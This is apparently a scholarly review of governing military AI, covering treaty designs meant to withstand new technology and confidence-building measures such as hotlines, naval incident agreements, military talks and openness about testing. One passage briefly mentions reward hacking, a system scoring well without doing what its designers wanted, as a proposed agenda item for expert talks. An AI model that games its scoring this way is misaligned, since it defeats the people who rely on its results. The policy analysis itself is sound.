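In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Matthijs Maas argued that the international debate focused too much on autonomous weapons, which are only some of the dangerous capabilities that military AI could produce. New technology might bypass rules aimed only at preserving human control over those weapons, so he asked how states could make rules that withstand future developments or adapt to them.

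Maas distinguished direct from indirect disruption. In direct disruption, a new capability does not fit the categories of an existing regime. Software that recommends targets, for example, affects whom an army kills but falls outside every definition of an autonomous weapon. In *New technologies and armament* (2020), Sibylle Bauer similarly described how new technologies blur the weapon categories on which arms control relies, and warned that shorter decision times could create an "illusion of human control".

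Indirect disruption leaves a rule applicable but changes the circumstances that gave it its purpose. New capabilities may change which risk matters most. A treaty on small drones could hold, for example, while faster command software made escalation between major powers the greater danger. New capabilities may also change what states want. A government that would have accepted a limit on autonomous drones in 2015 might refuse it after seeing jammers cut the link between pilots and their aircraft. They may also change what governments consider acceptable, which resembles Bode and Huelss's claim that military practice creates norms.

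The two kinds of disruption need different remedies. Negotiators can deal with direct disruption by interpreting or rewriting a definition, but better drafting will not help if a state has lost its reason to comply. Maas considered two objections to innovation-proof governance itself and weighed the advantages and shortcomings of three approaches to it, without offering a definitive blueprint. He wanted military AI to stay lawful, ethical, stabilising and safe, but these goals can conflict. For instance, faster missile defences might be lawful and save lives, yet leave less time to stop an accidental clash.

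### Rules designed to last

A resilient rule should keep working without amendment. One way to achieve this is to write early bans around a weapon's intended purpose, as Scharre and Lamberth advise, but this suits blinding lasers better than drones. A laser that blinds people permanently has few innocent uses, whereas a drone can serve several purposes and its maker can name the lawful one.

Arms control can also prohibit an effect. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. Blank (2025), in *New Treaty Law on Autonomous Weapons*, asks whether treaties from 1949, when computers were new, can still be sufficient. Their basic principles have outlasted many generations of weapons because they concern the people they protect more than the machines. But an effect is visible only after an attack, so such a rule cannot easily stop a state from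 building a dangerous weapon. The duty to spare civilians also does little to prevent a clash between two machines at sea, far from any civilians, from starting a war.

A general-purpose clause bans everything in a category except what is held for permitted purposes, instead of listing what is forbidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The convention therefore covered the Novichok nerve agents before they appeared on its list of controlled chemicals, which determines what states must declare to inspectors. The parties added the group to the list in November 2019, after Russian operatives used one of the agents in Salisbury in 2018.

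The chemical weapons treaty's approach would be harder to copy for AI. The treaty can allow toxic chemicals in industry and medicine because it forbids nearly all uses of them in war. States want to keep using AI in war, so a similar clause would have to separate acceptable military purposes from unacceptable ones. A clause covering "any system that helps to decide whom to attack" would include software that recommends targets, but also a radar screen.

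Interpretation can also extend a treaty's life. When the Arms Trade Treaty opened for signature, Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2013) warned that it would be only as watertight as states' interpretation of it, particularly as robotics transformed the arms industry. States can reinterpret a treaty much faster than they can amend it, but they can also do so to suit themselves. A government that sells a new kind of robot has an interest in finding that the treaty's existing categories don't cover it.

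### Rules that states can change

The alternative is to make rules easier to change, for example through a framework treaty like the CCW, to which the parties can add protocols as new problems appear. But each new protocol needs consensus, and the parties have adopted none since 2003. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, if the parties cannot agree, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds all of them. Military powers that would not accept the word "negotiate" in November 2026 are unlikely to let other states tighten limits on their weapons.

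Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* finds a model in existing law for each part of a treaty, in answer to the complaint that the technology is too new. These models would save drafting time, but they would not have saved much in Geneva, where the main obstacle was that some states did not want binding rules.

Persi Paoli and colleagues gave the fullest account of measures that need no new treaty. Their example was decision-support software, and they gave several reasons why a person's final say does not make it safe. "Hostile action" has no sharp boundary, unlike the question of whether an image shows a tank, and the software will apply one interpretation without alerting its users. Opponents can deceive it, as researchers did when they altered a plastic turtle so that an image classifier took it for a rifle. Several systems can also interact badly, as in the "flash crash"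 of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to erase nearly $1 trillion from the value of American shares within minutes. Persi Paoli and colleagues called such a system a "double black box" because users cannot see how it reaches its results and military secrecy stops outsiders from checking.

According to the study, a single treaty on military AI was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Arms control had usually concentrated on objects, because inspectors can count them, and the study considered whether future efforts should regulate behaviour as well. It recommended a combination of measures. Governments could issue national directives that define terms, assign responsibility at each stage of a system's life and set conditions for its use. CCW members could prepare a model directive for countries without one. Industry and governments could also agree on technical standards, such as how well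 a system must explain its results. Companies often adopt such standards voluntarily at first, and some of the standards later become legal or commercial requirements.

They also suggested building controls into the technology. A supplier could recall faulty software, as carmakers recall cars, and block its use until the army installed a fix. A drone could have a switch that sends it home when conditions change. Both ideas suit software that changes often. However, recalls would require the supplier to monitor its product continuously, which armies may not allow in wartime, and an automatic switch works only if the drone detects that something is wrong.

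The study proposed a rigorous review of directives about every five years to keep them up to date. Reviewers would ask whether a directive still fitted the technology, whether it was achieving its aims and whether it had caused unacceptable side effects. The last question reflected experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their control list, partly to protect human rights. The wording was so broad that it also threatened legitimate tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems and hindered security researchers.

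National rules can also be slow to change. The Pentagon took more than ten years to replace its 2012 directive. A scheduled review can weaken a rule. The balloon ban of 1899 expired before governments renewed it, and a state that dislikes a limit can wait for the expiry date. It is safer to require a review but keep the old rule in force until states agree on a new one, though this can prolong a bad rule.

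Domestic weapons reviews, which Anderson and Waxman favoured, adapt fastest because lawyers examine the actual system and can examine it again after an update. Anderson and Waxman report that in such reviews Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber technologies later. But a state that reviews its own weapons in secret gives its rivals little reason to hold back, so these reviews contribute more to compliance with the law of war than to arms control.

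### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent literature focuses even less on weapons themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the spread of modern AI into many military activities a more urgent problem than autonomy itself, which armies have long had in limited forms. Reinhold, in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, uses examples from Ukraine to argue that armies adopt commercial AI too quickly for the usual methods of assessing technology. Treaties are harder to time when technology moves from civilian to military use. Governments once knew of a weapons programme years before it produced anything, but a company can now release a civilian model that an army uses soon afterwards.

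One response is to reach developers before a military application exists. SIPRI's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (2020) explored how responsible research practices in universities and companies could serve the aims of arms control. This approach depends on developers' cooperation, however, and they may not know how an army will use a general-purpose model.

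*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes defining weapons that use modern AI by their behaviour. This accounts for the different ways a simple homing device and a weapon that learned from data can fail, which a rule based only on function would not capture. But "modern AI" refers to a technique, and the phrase will mean something else in ten years. The definition will last only if it describes behaviour precisely enough to work without that phrase.

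Someone also has to measure that behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares the problem with verifying a 1987 nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and methods for examining the inner workings of neural networks do not yet give results that all experts would accept. The pacing problem here is more about verification than about writing rules, because states could agree on a lasting rule about behaviour and still be unable to check whether the next model complies.

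Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recommends linked rules at several levels, emphasising behaviour and operational use. For example, a stable treaty could require human control over attacks, while an annex could specify how much time and information an officer needs before approving a target. Experts could revise the annex as the software changed. This arrangement would be as durable as the third rule from 2015 but somewhat clearer. The main difficulty is deciding who may change the annex, since a state that can veto every revision can let it go out of date.

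The Centre for European Policy's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, which examines AI-assisted targeting in recent wars, blames governments that undermined or resisted the rules more than the speed of the technology. Some states in the Geneva talks refused to negotiate even after agreeing on a definition, which supports this explanation. Delay then made the pacing problem worse, because militaries began using software that recommends targets in war while diplomats were still discussing weapons that select them.

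The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made little more progress between themselves. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, report that officials from the two countries resumed talks on AI in May, but a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) found little sign in June of an arms control agreement between them. An article for the ICRC (2018) had called for fast, flexible governance to complement treaties. Confidence-building measures appealed to many scholars for the same reason, since two governments can set up a hotline without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

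## What confidence-building measures do and when they work

A hotline lets one government ask another what it is doing. Because it forbids nothing and exposes no software, rivals can set one up while they still disagree about almost everything else. Most confidence-building measures (CBMs) are similarly modest. How much they can do about military AI depends on how much of the danger comes from misunderstanding, because governments can also start wars deliberately.

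### Cold War origins

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. This first hotline was a pair of telegraph circuits, one by wire and one by radio, and leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as Puscas noted in her 2024 report for UNIDIR.

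The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered the conduct of American and Soviet sailors and pilots, who had been shadowing and harassing each other. Some of their ships had collided. After years of talks, the two sides agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of ships, and to meet regularly to review incidents. Horowitz and Scharre say in their 2021 report for CNAS that the agreement attracted little notice at first compared with that year's nuclear agreements.

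The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic use in 1975, when 35 states meeting in Helsinki agreed to exchange information on major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe. These measures were voluntary. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm added on-site inspections to verify them. The Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added a yearly exchange of military information.

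Marie-France Desjardins, who published a study of the subject in 1996, sorted these measures into four kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it gives the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | The 1963 hotline | An explanation of an unusual act |
| Inspections and observers | Visits under the Vienna Document | A way to check the explanation |
| Rules of the road for military operations | The Incidents at Sea Agreement | A picture of normal conduct, which makes a departure from it stand out |
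| Limits on readiness and operations | A 1999 rule allowing one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years | More warning of an attack |

Limits on readiness come closest to arms control, but they restrict only what forces do, so states can keep the forces. Puscas found that states have seldom agreed to such limits in large multilateral talks and have preferred openness and cooperation. Other writers define CBMs more broadly. Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts arms control against proliferation as a CBM on capabilities, and hotlines and regular talks as CBMs on behaviour. Under that definition, it no longer makes sense to say that states accept CBMs more readily than arms control.

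### How information can prevent a war

The argument for CBMs assumes two states that both want to avoid war but would rather strike first than be struck. Each can see what the other does but has to guess why. If one state moves its forces as a precaution, the other may mistake this for preparation for an attack and move its own, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* describes CBMs as a way to reduce this suspicion by exchanging information about capabilities and intentions.

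The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked as a confidence-building measure in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. Washington sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going. Without the message, Soviet commanders would have had no explanation for American warplanes flying towards a war in which Moscow's allies were fighting.

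A message helps only as far as the other side believes it. Suppose that an uncrewed boat fires on a patrol ship, and the ship's government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival meant to attack. The rival calls to say that the boat malfunctioned. A government that had made an honest mistake would call nine times in ten, but one that had planned the attack might make the same call half the time, as a lie. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to

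(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12 percent.

Now suppose that the rival also withdraws its other boats, and that an attacker would do this only one time in twenty. Replacing 0.5 with 0.05 brings the chance down to just over 1 percent. The figures are invented, but the result holds generally: a step is more reassuring when an attacker would be less willing to take it. Honest and dishonest governments can both make statements easily, so inspections and withdrawals build more confidence than statements do, but states are slower to agree to them.

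Confidence-building measures (CBMs) can start without trust between the two sides, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that states often introduce them in "trustless" environments. But both sides must want to avoid war. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massed near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded on 24 February. The procedure could not stop a war that Russia had chosen, although Russia's silence was a warning.

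Openness also carries risks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that sharing information about military AI could reveal what a state's systems can do, or help a rival make its own systems more reliable and therefore more dangerous. Ideally, a measure would improve only safety, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Horowitz acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

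### The dangers that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2021

Horowitz and Scharre thought CBMs might reduce several risks from military AI. One was that combat would become too fast for people to control, which Chinese writers had called a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans "hyperwar". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Commanders might hand decisions to machines simply because they expected the enemy to do so. A minor mistake could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone stepped in, and governments might find it hard to end the war.

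Competition could also lead armed forces to skimp on testing. This pressure is greatest just before and during wars. In World War II, for example, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. If each state expects its rivals to field untested AI, each has a reason to do the same, and the result is a "race to the bottom" on safety. Horowitz and Scharre also saw some pressure to test thoroughly, because armed forces want weapons that work.

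A system might pass its tests and still behave badly in a crisis. An officer given an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can use judgement when something unexpected happens, but the AI systems of 2021 followed their programming even when it no longer suited the situation. A government that sent them into a contested area was committing itself in advance to actions it might later regret.

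Even if an autonomous system did exactly what its makers intended, the other side might not know that. When such a system opens fire, its target has to guess whether political leaders ordered the attack, a local commander set the system up badly or the software failed. Armies use autonomy partly so that machines can carry on after losing contact, so the machines may be impossible to recall and could go on fighting after a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compared this to the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which armies fought because news of a peace treaty had not yet reached them.

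Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that human forces also misread orders, act without authority and fall out of contact. They thought machines would make these problems worse but did not estimate by how much, which is a weakness in the argument.

CBMs suit some of these dangers better than others. A hotline directly addresses doubt about intentions, and advance notice that some machines may be out of contact could help a ceasefire survive. More openness about testing might weaken the fear that drives rivals to cut corners. But two machines that react to each other within seconds will finish their first exchange before anyone can use a hotline. A call could then affect only what the leaders did next, so the useful measures at that speed are those that states agree on beforehand.

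The consequences also depend on where a system fails. In her 2022 framing paper for UNIDIR, Puscas observed that a tactical mistake in planning a mission need not raise tensions, but a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis could have grave results. UNIDIR's *AI international security* (2023) later separated risks from the technology itself, such as poor safety or vulnerability to hacking, from risks to relations between states, such as miscalculation and proliferation. CBMs between governments mainly address the second kind of risk. For the first, they can only encourage engineers to fix an unreliable system.

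### What has changed since 2021

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that militaries were only beginning to adopt AI and that its use would be limited and incremental in the near term. Armies have since used it in Ukraine and the Middle East, so parts of their analysis are out of date.

Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand broad guidance. This is no longer true, because large language models can apply an instruction in ordinary words to a situation that nobody described to them in advance. A commander must now worry instead about whether the model will interpret the instruction as the commander would, and whether anyone will notice if it does not.

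Horowitz's 2026 article accordingly gives more attention to the people who use the machines. He expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first users trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations match what it can do. He thinks the danger is greatest at the start because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. In 2003, for instance, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after relying on software that misidentified them. Horowitz also cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not report, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

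A more capable system can make some accidents more likely, at least for a time, because people stop checking it. Better technology also does little to reduce doubt about intentions. The crew of a ship under fire cannot tell whether the attacking machine is reliable, and if machines seldom malfunction, a government that blames an attack on a malfunction will be harder to believe.

### Conditions for success

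In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney examined the conditions that had produced the Cold War measures and concluded that similar measures were unlikely to succeed unless states adapted them to the present. They reasoned that war has implicit rules, and that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes these rules until they have fought with it. Until then, two rivals may expect different rules, and each may break one that only the other recognizes. Talking could help them learn this sooner and with less harm than fighting.

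They also thought states could start with a small measure and add others, but only if the first steps built trust, as Puscas reported in 2022. Romansky cites their article for the view that CBMs are most useful where a contested technology creates uncertainty and where norms can guide states without legal enforcement. Horowitz and Scharre stressed the more basic condition that CBMs rely on shared interests, above all in avoiding an unintended war.

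Cold War confidence-building measures are hard to adapt to AI. An observer at a military exercise could count tanks, but cannot count algorithms or see how much autonomy a drone has. Private companies also develop much of the technology, so governments may not have all the information they would need to exchange. Several armies now have combat experience with AI, which has changed the need to learn about it before fighting. But the United States and China have no such experience against each other, and a misunderstanding between them could do the most harm.

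#### India and China

Fighting on the border between India and China tested whether CBMs work in a crisis. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 restrict the use of firearms near the disputed line between the two armies. In June 2020, soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths among its own. Horowitz and Scharre concluded that the agreements did not prevent the fighting but probably reduced deaths, because both sides generally avoided using guns.

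That reading is plausible, though both countries have nuclear weapons and had other reasons to keep the fighting small. The "no shooting" rule had the advantages of a focal point because it was simple and soldiers on both sides would know at once if someone broke it. A rule about how much autonomy a patrol drone may have would not be simple, and soldiers could not tell at once if someone broke it.

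#### The United States and China at sea and in the air

Washington and Beijing signed an agreement in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In 2014 the two countries added two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Four years later a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the American destroyer *Decatur*. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

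These encounters look deliberate rather than the result of misunderstanding. China wants American surveillance aircraft to stay away from its coast, and dangerous flying may discourage them. A rule that made the flights safer would mainly benefit the United States, which wants to continue them. American and Soviet interests were more alike in 1972, because both navies operated around the world and each could harass the other. Even so, Horowitz claims only that the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

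The talks have also been fragile. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Lawfare reports that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to reopen military talks and begin a dialogue between their governments on AI. Horowitz and Scharre had warned that such dialogue is hardest when states need it most. China could use the military talks as leverage because it expected the United States to miss them more than China would.

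#### Cyberspace

Cyber capabilities, like military AI, are hard for other states to see or count. Views differ on whether cyber CBMs have worked. Horowitz and Scharre thought these measures had achieved little because states had not agreed on basic definitions, some wanted to avoid limits, and the United States, China and Russia had no clear common interest. Delegates whom UNIDIR consulted in 2024 said that cyber CBMs had worked well at the regional level.

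Judgements of cyber confidence-building measures differ because they use different tests of success. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted sets of these measures in 2013 and 2016. Members name officials whom others can contact, share their policies and exchange lists of the terms they use, with the aim of eventually agreeing on a glossary. This is progress if success means that governments adopt measures and take part in them. Horowitz and Scharre looked for a change in how the major powers behave, and by that standard there has been much less progress.

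The glossary suggests a way around disputes over the meaning of "AI", since states can exchange definitions before they agree on one. Delegates also pointed to outer space, where states developed CBMs without defining a space weapon. Those measures stalled because governments could not agree on how to implement them without revealing secrets, and commercial operators developed their own practices.

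### Whether voluntary measures bind anyone

Puscas cautioned in 2022 that a state can carry out only the measures it likes, use them to deceive others or drop them after a change of government. The clearest example of such problems is the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members exchange yearly forms on laboratories, vaccine production and outbreaks of disease. Her 2024 report describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger and more persistent problem. A form that mistakenly contradicts public information about a country's laboratories can also arouse the suspicion it was meant to remove.

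But the same report also argues that once states have followed a practice for decades, others come to expect it, and a government that abruptly stops can face a stern political reaction. Puscas gives the example of reporting to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Voluntary measures can also attract states that would refuse a treaty. Romansky argues that exchanging information can build confidence even without verification.

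Some of the best-known CBMs were more than voluntary. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, is a formal agreement, though either side can leave with six months' notice. Its legal form probably mattered less than each navy's ability to retaliate against the other, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's finding that legal status made little difference to whether limits on weapons held. A political promise backed by the threat of retaliation may therefore bind states more firmly than a treaty without that threat.

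Such promises constrain some governments more than others, however. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that democracies often have internal procedures to ensure they comply with what they sign. If a democracy holds back a military programme because of a voluntary code and its rival only pretends to, the democracy is worse off than if neither had promised anything. This gives states a reason to prefer measures, such as hotlines, that do them little harm if the other side cheats. Limits on readiness may do more harm in that case.

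### A step towards arms control or a substitute for it

Many supporters of CBMs see them as a first step toward arms control. Lamberth and Scharre argued that concrete steps, such as regular dialogue with competitors about how they might use AI in war, could improve the chances of arms control later. The UN secretary-general's 2018 disarmament agenda described transparency and confidence-building as a possible baseline for legally binding measures. Romansky called CBMs a bridge between voluntary cooperation and rules that might one day be binding.

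Some governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that confidence-building measures (CBMs) will give its opponents something to offer instead. The ten states that proposed a roadmap towards a new protocol in 2022 and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, said that CBMs should not substitute for a binding instrument. Pakistan argued that such measures are meaningful only against a background of binding rules. Turkey, by contrast, wanted a step-by-step approach that gave CBMs priority. Britain said in 2023 that a treaty could not replace CBMs and would need them for its implementation, but that CBMs did not rule out a treaty.

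Puscas noticed that what states say about CBMs follows their positions on the treaty, so their statements are poor evidence of what CBMs lead to. Cold War history is ambiguous evidence for the optimists' view. The Helsinki measures of 1975 came before the Stockholm and Vienna agreements and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but that process took fifteen years, and most of the progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy. Better relations may have produced both the CBMs and the 1990 treaty. In cyberspace, the measures of 2013 and 2016 have not led to comparable limits on weapons.

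The fear that CBMs will take the place of a treaty also applies only to governments that would otherwise have accepted one. Russia and the United States have their own reasons to oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons and would probably do so even without CBMs. The risk is more realistic for undecided governments, which might join a voluntary scheme, tell their voters that they had acted, and lose interest in negotiating.

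If the major powers agreed on CBMs for AI, it would show that they can cooperate to avoid accidents they all fear. This would be useful practice for managing more advanced AI, where accidents may also be a shared danger. It would be much weaker evidence that they would give up a capability they wanted.

Romansky uses the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as a model, although the act excludes systems developed solely for military purposes. She recommends that governments follow the EU in turning broad principles into specific duties, sorting uses by risk, involving companies and experts, and creating a body to oversee the rules. She also treats the years of negotiation themselves as a CBM. But EU members are mostly allies with common courts, while CBMs are meant for states that fear each other. Romansky even says that the mere existence of eight international initiatives on military AI can count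 as a kind of CBM, but a definition that broad leaves no way for a CBM to fail. Desjardins had already warned against "overselling the process" in the subtitle of her 1996 study.

### What states told UNIDIR they would accept

In May 2024 UNIDIR invited delegates from every regional group at the United Nations to a closed workshop and asked them to rate possible CBMs for AI. They gave each measure one score for political acceptability and another for expected impact, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). These are some of the average scores that Puscas reported:

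| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share lessons from testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

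The most acceptable measure was one that a government can take alone, without revealing anything it would rather hide from a rival. Agreement on high-risk uses had the highest expected impact but was less acceptable, probably because it could lead to a political commitment. The new expert group ranked lowest on both impact and acceptability. Some delegates worried that it would duplicate existing talks, and small delegations would struggle to staff another forum. Puscas suggested that a code of conduct may have lost support among states that wanted a treaty and did not want to weaken their position in Geneva.

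Most of the averages are close, and Puscas cautioned that a larger group might have answered differently. The delegates were also rating ideas, which is easier than carrying them out. Even so, military talks scored well on both measures. They require only attendance, though the American and Chinese record suggests that even attendance can be too much to expect in a crisis.

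## Measures on dialogue, principles and testing

Between 2019 and 2021, American researchers listed several of the measures that delegates scored for UNIDIR in 2024. Under these measures, a state would talk to a rival, announce how it intends to use military AI, or disclose how it tests its systems. Measures on testing are the hardest to judge, because a rival that learns to test properly has fewer accidents but also better weapons.

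### National principles

The easiest measure is for a government to publish principles for its own forces. In early 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five principles that an advisory board had proposed the year before. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that such a list could lower risk in two ways. Officials who want more testing can cite the list against colleagues who want to skip testing, and rivals who find the list credible may feel encouraged to take the same care.

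The first effect is more plausible because it does not depend on a foreign government's trust. The second can backfire, because a state that proclaims AI ethics while using AI for repression at home loses credibility and may discredit the principle if other governments say nothing.

Publishing a policy also exposes a government to criticism that it could avoid by staying silent. At a March 2021 panel hosted by CNAS, Kerstin Vignard described the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as an important act of transparency, and recalled that the United States drew a lot of criticism for it because it went first.

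### Talks between experts and between militaries

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, the unofficial kind that Geist had recommended. Participants can explore ideas that no official could raise, because nothing they say commits anyone. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that this lack of commitment also limits what the talks can achieve. Some of the value may come years later, if participants enter government.

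The main danger of Track II talks is a leak. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes leaks that spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems from those that accidentally reveal how advanced one's own systems are. In CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, the article version of a policy brief they published in 2019, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania complained that no single office in Washington seemed to keep track of these meetings, so officials might not know what American experts had learned. They also wanted "Track 1.5" talks, which mix officials with outsiders, and proposed a technical agenda that included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

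It is hard to show that any such dialogue has prevented a crisis. UNIDIR (2026) cited the Brookings–Tsinghua talks as good practice, and official American and Chinese talks on AI followed in 2024. But Biden and Xi had arranged the official talks themselves, and nobody has established how much the experts contributed.

Talks between militaries can deal with particular machines. For example, if a navy sends an uncrewed vessel into disputed waters, officers on the other side could ask what it will do when their ships come close. Horowitz and Scharre thought that governments would feel less need to look tough in private, and that a conversation, unlike a public statement, allows questions. They also wanted militaries to ask each other about automation in nuclear forces. Talks can fail if one side refuses to attend, as China has done. An officer may also mislead the other side, which is more serious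 than a professor doing so because commanders may act on what they hear.

### A code of conduct

A code of conduct is a written set of principles, usually not legally binding, that several states accept. Horowitz and Scharre hoped the major military powers would join one, but thought that even a code among like-minded countries would make those countries' behaviour more predictable.

They listed several ways a code could go wrong. A vague code might use up the political energy for anything more specific, while negotiations over a detailed one might collapse. States that disliked the draft could start rival processes, as had arguably happened with codes for cyberspace. They leaned towards a loose code that did not restrict capabilities because, as with other voluntary promises, honest states would be exposed to cheats. Such a code is safe to join, but members learn little about each other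 from their membership.

In 2021, Vignard thought the United Nations was unlikely to agree binding rules on autonomy or any other arms control subject. The pandemic had made agreement harder, since some governments refused to negotiate or take formal decisions online. She wanted states to reduce risks without waiting until they could verify compliance, which would take years. She also complained that delegations in Geneva would call the technology revolutionary and, in the next sentence, say that it needed no new rules.

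### Openness about testing

Test and evaluation is how a military checks that a system works as intended before fielding it. Machine learning makes this difficult, partly because militaries have little data on rare events such as a nuclear attack. Helen Toner of CSET said on the panel that it was "really not clear" how to test a weapon based on machine learning.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed four measures. Leaders could say publicly that testing matters, and preferably fund it. Governments could publish their testing procedures without describing the systems they test. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of weapons, promoting the practice abroad but keeping the reviews themselves secret. States could also agree on common testing standards, which would be unenforceable but could serve as a reference for friendly governments. Finally, civilian scientists from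 rival countries could work together on AI safety. The model was the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit.

Abhishek Gupta (2020), summarising Imbrie and Kania's brief, suggests that shared standards could let states compare how well their systems tell military targets from civilian ones, and how each government weighs false alarms against missed threats. For example, a ship's defences that almost never miss an attacker will probably fire at more harmless boats. A neighbour's coastguard would therefore like to know how the navy has set them, but disclosing this could also help an attacker.

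A government may also neglect the testing it publicly praises. Toner wondered why American leaders did not say more plainly that machine learning was not ready for the battlefield, which she called an "open secret". She thought telling Russia and China this would serve American interests. Scharre heard senior officials mostly urging the Pentagon to go faster and leave testing for later. Horowitz countered that the Pentagon understood the problem better than outsiders thought, and that the best evidence was how little risky AI it had deployed.

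That evidence was ambiguous in 2021, since an army may field few AI systems because it is slow or because it is careful. The evidence has since weakened. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, describe an "AI-first" Pentagon that wants AI to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". They also report that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former leader.

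### When it pays to help a rival test

Every list that covered testing with rivals noted the dilemma that making a rival's systems safer could also make them more effective. Imbrie and Kania warned in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* that collaboration on safety might let competitors deploy military AI "more quickly and effectively". Horowitz and Scharre wrote that a state would have to weigh the danger of a rival's unsafe systems against the danger of its effective ones, but neither pair explained how to do so.

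An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows what the answer depends on. Let *a* be the chance over ten years that a rival's faulty systems start a war nobody wanted, *d* the chance that the rival starts one deliberately, and *L* what one's own side would lose in either war. The expected loss is (*a* + *d*)*L*. Help with testing lowers *a*, but it raises *L* because the rival's weapons work better, and it may raise *d* if the rival becomes bolder. With 0 for the situation without help and 1 for the situation with it, helping pays if

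(*a*₁ + *d*₁)*L*₁ < (*a*₀ + *d*₀)*L*₀.

In each case below, help cuts the chance of an accidental war from 2 to 1.5 percent and raises the loss in a war from 100 to 105.

| Situation | Chance of deliberate war | Expected loss without help | Expected loss with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate war is the larger danger | 5%, unchanged | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| The same, but the rival becomes bolder | Rises from 5% to 5.5% | 7.0 | 7.4 |
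| Accidental war is the larger danger | 1%, unchanged | 3.0 | 2.6 |

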